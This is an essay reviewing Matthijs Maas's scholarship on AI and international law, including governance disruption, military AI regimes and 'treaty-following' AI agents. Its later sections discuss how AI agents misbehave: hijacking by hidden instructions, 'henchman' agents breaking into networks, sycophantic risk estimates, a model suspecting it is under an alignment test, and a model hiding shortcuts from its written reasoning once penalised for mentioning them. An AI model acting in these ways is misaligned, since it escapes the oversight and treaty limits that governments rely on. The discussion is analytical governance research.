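Maas uses the term governance disruption for the ways AI changes the content, operation or political standing of law itself. He set out three forms (development, displacement and destruction) in the 2019 article. In 2020, he and several co-authors applied them to law in general in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*.

In development, AI exposes a gap in the law and lawmakers repair it. Maritime law, for instance, long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so states have to amend it before ships without crews can sail under clear rules. Chesterman agrees with Maas that AI rarely leaves a complete legal vacuum. AI mostly speeds up or alters activities that some state already regulates, whereas space travel took people to places where no state had jurisdiction.

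Displacement means that AI takes over work that lawyers, diplomats or inspectors now do. For example, software could compare satellite images and report that a state has built a missile site in breach of a treaty. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, Maas (2021) describes three routes. States could automate rule-making and dispute settlement, or automate monitoring and enforcement. They could also rely less on rules by controlling behaviour through technology, such as a chip that will not run outside an approved country. Maas says legal automation could repair conflicts between treaties, but warns that it could instead speed up the fragmentation of international law.

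In 2019 Maas thought the prospects for an automated international law were slim, and he still sets narrow limits. He writes in the newsletter that states should automate only the parts that are completely uncontested, and he excludes areas where openness conflicts with security or where someone could easily deceive the system with false data. Arms control often has both problems. A military base that is open enough for software to check may reveal secrets to a rival, and a government that intends to cheat has an incentive to plant misleading evidence. The limits are sensible, but they confine automation to the areas of international law that need the least help. Software can still be useful in contested areas if it only alerts human inspectors. The question of how far to trust software's judgement becomes harder in Maas's later work on AI agents that interpret treaties.

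Destruction means that AI erodes a body of law. Rayón-Viña's example from the book is cyberweapons, which leave no clear physical trace for an inspector to find, so the law cannot adapt to them even where governments see the need. States can also use AI against the law directly, by manipulating public opinion or exploiting weaknesses in international institutions. In 2019 Maas emphasised a further cause, the new strategic capabilities that AI gives powerful states. A government that expects to win a contest has less reason to accept limits in return for its rival's restraint. He concluded that legal development could handle many of the problems in principle, but that in practice AI would damage key areas of international law and might make some regimes obsolete.

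International law has weakened since then, but it is hard to blame AI, because the paralysis of the WTO's appeals court and the end of New START both had other causes. The prediction may still come true, but these events do not confirm it. Maas is more hopeful in the book, where he rejects the "epistemic and political pessimism" of treating AI's course as unknowable or inevitable.

Rayón-Viña thinks Maas describes these disruptions clearly but says too little about who gains and who loses from each reform. She also asks why anyone who profits from opacity or rapid change would agree to restrain themselves. For example, better rules for tracing cyberattacks would protect hospitals, but they would also expose the operations of an intelligence agency that collects software flaws for its own use. The agency is likely to oppose the rules even if every lawyer agrees that the legal gap exists. Someone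 has to penalize refusal, for instance by closing a market to companies that will not disclose what they know. This only works for governments with a market that companies cannot afford to lose.

### Five steps, applied to military AI

Maas's last subject is the regime complex, in which governance of an issue is divided among many institutions. Cihon and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single world body in 2020. Maas expects AI governance to remain divided, and he sees advantages in this. He proposes analysing such a system in five steps, which cover its origins, its present institutions, its trends, their consequences, and strategies for improving it. Military AI is a good test case because states have discussed it for longer than most other AI issues.

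An analyst studying a regime's origins first asks who wants it and whether it is politically possible. Chesterman traces the effort to regulate autonomous weapons to the campaigners and academics who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium. The next year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, took up the question, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A general ban therefore looks unlikely.

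Among present institutions, the experts' group deals with lethal autonomous weapons. The non-binding declaration on responsible military use has a wider scope than that, while the Biden-Xi understanding is narrower. The laws of war apply to every weapon but were written for human decisions. The largest gap may be systems like Maven, which recommend targets and leave the attack to people. The talks on autonomous weapons mostly don't cover these systems, although the strike on the school in Minab shows how much damage bad recommendations can do.

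In the trends stage, the analyst looks for signs that institutions are converging or drifting apart. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes how rival models for governing AI appeared within two weeks in July 2026. The UN opened its Global Dialogue in Geneva, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded American standards body, and Xi Jinping presented a China-led initiative in Shanghai. These plans mainly concern civilian AI, but the line between civilian and military AI is becoming less clear. In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out publicly over Anthropic's request that the armed forces not use its general-purpose model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Rules aimed at either civilian developers or armed forces may now affect the other.

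**Consequences** concern whether the system works and whether states accept it as legitimate. The experts' group has spent years discussing the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control" without producing a treaty. Many governments that feared autonomous weapons quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathised with its defence against Russia. Participation in AI governance as a whole is also uneven. In 2024 a UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was the principal researcher, found that seven countries belonged to all seven main international initiatives and about a hundred belonged to none. Maas calls the discussion "underinclusive", but Chesterman points out that Maas gives the Global South only one substantive paragraph.

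Maas's strategies are meant to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent. According to Chesterman, he sees growing support for a red line against AI in nuclear command and control. He also thinks small groups of like-minded states could settle a norm first and spread it later. For military AI, a few nuclear powers could agree on wording about launch decisions, and wider forums could then adopt it so that their texts do not conflict. Chesterman replies that norms may take too long to develop this way. The group would also need to include the United States, China and Russia.

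The steps help an analyst notice gaps and conflicts, but Maas deliberately leaves out what the rules should achieve because those goals may change. This keeps the method useful to people who disagree about those goals, but a set of institutions could be coherent and resilient and still permit almost every military use of AI. Chesterman finds it hard at times to see which problem Maas wants to solve, and would begin with red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain.

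### Who would do the governing

Chesterman's main objection is about power. He counted more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and argues that the word hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. A few companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to bringing their digital technology laws into line with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Chesterman also argues that major international institutions come out of crises, as the United Nations did after the Second World War and the IAEA did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

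In the newsletter, Maas answers the broader doubt that the multilateral system is fit to govern AI. He says international governance has never been easy or complete, and that a regime can be effective without being a centralised, worldwide treaty. The conditions for governing a technology have often changed suddenly, sometimes beyond what people had thought politically possible, and could again. He adds that many of the book's lessons also apply to national law.

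The argument about sudden change fits Chesterman's history quite well. If a crisis creates an opening, governments will probably use whatever designs are available, so it helps to have worked them out beforehand. However, the crisis may come too late or be too large to recover from.

National law is the better reply to the objection about companies. Developers need chips, electricity, customers and courts, and states control or regulate access to all of them. American chip controls have shown that a government can restrict what developers abroad can build. But relying on national law gives up much of the book's global ambition, because the few governments with enough leverage over developers would make the rules, and the hundred or so countries outside the main initiatives would have little say.

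## AI agents built to obey treaties, 2025–2026

A few months after the book appeared, Maas turned from how AI strains international agreements to how it might help states keep them. In *Treaty-Following AI* (December 2025), he and Tobi Olasunkanmi discuss AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and then plan and act with little further guidance. Governments could use them for intelligence work, logistics, trade or cyber operations. A treaty-following agent would carry out its state's instructions but refuse actions that would breach a named treaty.

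### Why agreements on AI are hard to keep

Suppose two governments agree that their AI agents will not attack each other's power grids. Each would like to see the instructions the other gives its agents, but the records of those instructions also contain military secrets. Arms control has long faced this trade-off between transparency and security.

Promises to share the benefits of AI have a different weakness. A country leading in AI might offer others part of the future gains so that they do not race to catch up. If its lead then grew very large, the others could not hold it to the promise.

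Agents may also break a treaty when nobody has ordered them to. An attacker can hijack one by feeding it hidden instructions, or a badly trained one may ignore its limits. Maas and Olasunkanmi pay most attention to "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but have no regard for law. A henchman told to prepare for trade talks might break into the other side's network because that would help. A human official might refuse, leak the plan to a newspaper, or fear prosecution after a change of government, but these checks don't apply to a henchman. Experiments support the concern, since people who delegated tasks to machines often found ways to get dishonest results without asking for them outright, and machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

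The victim of such a break-in cannot tell whether the government ordered it and will probably assume that it did. Even a government that intends to comply therefore needs a way to show that its agents will too.

### From national law to a treaty

The proposal adapts *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They argue for agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants something harmful. Developers could build moral limits into it, but people disagree about morality, whereas laws have an official text, a democratic origin and courts to settle disputes. The case is strongest for agents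 that work for governments, because legal immunity and pardons make it hard to punish officials after they break the law.

Punishment is even harder between states, since a powerful state can often ignore a judgment against it. But the democratic argument is weaker for treaties, which rest on the consent of governments and not on a worldwide democratic process. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge this, though they think government consent gives a treaty more legitimacy than rules written by one company or one country.

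They replace the whole body of national law with an AI-guiding treaty, meaning one treaty text and its supporting institutions. They also limit the proposal to agents that states deploy. Because an agent can consult a very long document each time it acts, negotiators could write separate rules for a particular military base or undersea cable, or rules that apply only if a certain technology appears. But longer texts take more effort to negotiate and are more likely to contain contradictions.

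### How the agent decides

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one simple way to build such an agent, using a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In an invented example, two states have agreed that their agents will not "interfere with" the ports, power stations and hospitals on a list. One state tells its agent to find out whether a foreign shipping company is evading sanctions. The agent plans to scan the company's network, which shares equipment with a listed port.

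1. The agent checks the goal and each planned action for treaty problems. The goal is lawful, but the scan might affect the port.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what it could mean. "Interfere" might cover any unauthorised access, or only access that disrupts the port.
3. Since the text does not settle this, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's arbitral body, and ranks the possible readings. An earlier ruling turned on whether a service had slowed down, so the agent favours the reading that requires disruption.
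4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares it with an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or the arbitral body can define. The scan could slow the port's equipment, and the agent puts the chance of a breach at 20%. The treaty sets the limit at 5%.
5. It refuses to run the scan and looks for an alternative. It suggests buying commercial ship-tracking data, which carries a risk below 1%.

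A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use rules of thumb in routine cases, reuse reasoning from similar earlier cases, or consult a specialised legal agent.

A limit on the risk of each action can still allow many breaches. If an agent takes 100 actions with an independent 4% risk each, it will commit four breaches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. An agent might make tens of thousands of decisions a year. Most would carry almost no risk, but the parties would need to limit the total risk as well. The risks may also be linked. If 100 scans all depend on the same doubtful reading of "interfere", a single ruling could make them all breaches.

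The estimate could also be biased, because training often makes models sycophantic, meaning they favour answers their users will like. If sycophancy towards its government lowered an agent's estimate from 20% to 4%, the agent would pass the check and run the scan.

### The state remains responsible

The law places duties on persons, a category that includes companies and states but not AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, because no existing law applies to either. *Law-Following AI* proposes to solve this by making AI agents a new kind of legal actor, with duties but no rights.

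At the August 2025 workshop in Cambridge, some scholars feared this idea would draw attention away from the companies that build agents. Others objected that an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this but expect that agents would need far fewer rights than people do.

Maas and Olasunkanmi avoid the dispute by treating the treaty as a design constraint, much like the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its models. Only the states have duties under the treaty; the agent just has to work out whether an action would breach them.

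A sophisticated agent might still reason that it is free to act because it is neither a party to the treaty nor an official of a party. Private companies are in a similar position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since their only duties come from the national laws that implement it. The states could close the agent's loophole by naming the models that the treaty covers. Maas and Olasunkanmi also want to settle who is responsible for an agent's acts, because otherwise a breach by the agent might not count as a breach by its state.

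The proposal rejects international legal personality for agents. Even companies generally lack it, and making agents separate legal persons would blur the responsibility of the state that made the promise. A state could make agents persons under its own law, as some have done with ships and temples, but this could be politically contentious, and the proposal does not need it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi would attribute the agent's conduct directly to the state that deploys it. They rely on the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state can be responsible for the conduct of an entity that depends on it completely, for conduct under its instructions or control, and for conduct it adopts as its own. An agent runs on computing power that the state provides and takes its instructions from officials,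 so its conduct seems to qualify. However, the Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that the whole act need not be human, and that people still deploy and instruct the agent.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state controls its AI agent, even one that might ignore it, because the state can cut off the agent's computing power at any moment, which it cannot do to a human militia. But Maas warned in a 2018 article on accidents that AI systems can act faster than a person can intervene, which makes this power less reassuring. It also weakens the case for benefit-sharing, where Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that agents could make promises nearly irrevocable, because a government could shut down the agent that delivers the benefits.

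A fairly simple remedy for the legal uncertainty, which they also suggest, is a clause that makes each party responsible for any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. But no clause can remove the ability to switch such a system off.

### Who interprets the treaty

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers how the parties have applied the treaty and what other rules bind them. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may also consult records of the negotiations.

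The Convention does not require an interpreter to be human. The agent's reading would guide only its own behaviour and bind no one else. This makes the proposal more modest than an automated court, and easier to reconcile with Maas's view that states should automate only the uncontested parts of international law.

Finding reliable sources may be harder than the legal reasoning. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public, and evidence of how states apply a treaty can be forged. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Treaty-following agents could be safer if they used only authenticated records. But government lawyers tend to choose whichever defensible reading suits their client, and states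 may want agents that do the same, so two agents following the same treaty could differ on what it allows them to do.

The Convention also lets parties agree on special meanings for treaty terms. They could define terms such as "self-replication", which have no settled meaning in international law, and set up an arbitral body whose rulings the agents would follow. That body could also rule on hypothetical cases.

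This option suits agents better because it gives them clearer rules and keeps a human authority over their interpretations. It is also harder to negotiate, because governments must agree on precise definitions and on who will judge them, which is much of what makes an AI treaty difficult. The parties may later turn against the body they created, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals court.

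### Legal skill and hidden reasoning

AI models have become much better at law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading international law moot court. The briefs received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. Judges found them clear and well organised but weaker in legal analysis. Since a brief argues for one side, a high score is also weak evidence that a model would judge its own government's plans fairly.

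The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested whether models use the method they describe. They asked about customary international law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. The models correctly explained how to identify such law and gave plausible answers. Deeks and Hollis then asked how the models had reached those answers, and found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of the evidence of state practice that the method requires. Newer models may do better, but a convincing explanation does not prove that an agent followed the right steps.

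Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might not need to understand the agents' reasoning. They could test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the results, much as people assess human judges by their consistency. However, in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in an alignment test. This makes good test results weaker evidence of what an agent would do in a real operation, though it does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

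Reading the agent's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly, and it left a much larger share of the shortcuts it took unmentioned. Google avoids such penalties on purpose, but a government whose agents kept raising treaty problems would have a motive to train them to stop.

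### Checking a rival's agent

If the limits are built into the agent, inspectors have less need to read a government's orders, but they do need to know that the government uses the same agent it showed them. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave this problem open but list some possible checks. Inspectors could compare the model in a data centre with the approved version, or monitor energy use for signs of computation that the agent's written reasoning does not account for. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that compares samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent.

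These checks work only on computers that the inspectors know about. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that data centres are hard to hide, because rivals can look for their energy use and spy on suspicious sites. But running one agent takes far less computing power than training a model, and a state could run an unrestricted agent on a secret network or through a contractor. It could also divide a forbidden operation among several agents, and each part might appear lawful on its own. Inspectors would also have to repeat the checks for every new version of a model.

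The proposal therefore eases the trade-off between transparency and security without removing it. Inspectors would see fewer orders but would need access to some of the most sensitive computers a government has.

The difficulty of checking compliance also depends on what the treaty covers. If agents must deliver a share of some resource every month, the recipient will notice a missed delivery, even if it cannot force the other side to resume. A ban on cyberattacks is harder to check because attacks are hard to trace to a particular state. A ban on using agents for AI research inside a government's own networks would be harder still.

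The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, reported in November 2026 that thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It advised governments to start with rules they can verify and to build the means of checking them. By that standard, a treaty on deliveries would be a better first trial for treaty-following agents than a ban on secret research.

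### How strictly an agent should obey

Participants in the 2025 workshop compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. If agents applied every rule exactly, rules that officials rarely enforce could suddenly apply everywhere, including in cases legislators never had in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that, for many laws, agents should probably not obey perfectly.

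The workshop preceded the treaty paper, but this objection may be even stronger for treaties. Negotiators often choose vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones, and a strict agent would reopen the disagreement. The acceptable-risk limit lets the parties decide how cautious agents should be, if they can agree on a number.

An autonomous weapon with loose rules may kill civilians, while an overcautious one may refuse to fire on a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and nobody has found a formula for that. A 5% limit on risk would not help much if the agent had no sound way to estimate the risk.

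These laws also mostly regulate how armed forces use weapons, not how engineers design them. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that design rules make sense where people cannot supervise a weapon closely enough to keep its use lawful. People may well be unable to supervise highly autonomous agents that closely.

Other participants thought liability might be enough to control private companies' agents. Sceptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance does not seem to have led companies to protect themselves better. Few disputed that liability would deter governments' AI agents less than it deters human officials, and governments' agents are the ones Maas and Olasunkanmi want to bind.

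### Maas's current work

The workshop proceedings, which Maas co-wrote, came out in May 2026 and are the newest of the selected publications on his LawAI page. In its *Annual Report 2025*, LawAI announced a second workshop on law-following AI for June 2026 and the expansion of a new research programme on automated governance. Maas mentioned in his newsletter that he had received a contract from Cambridge University Press for another book in October 2025, but he did not give its subject.
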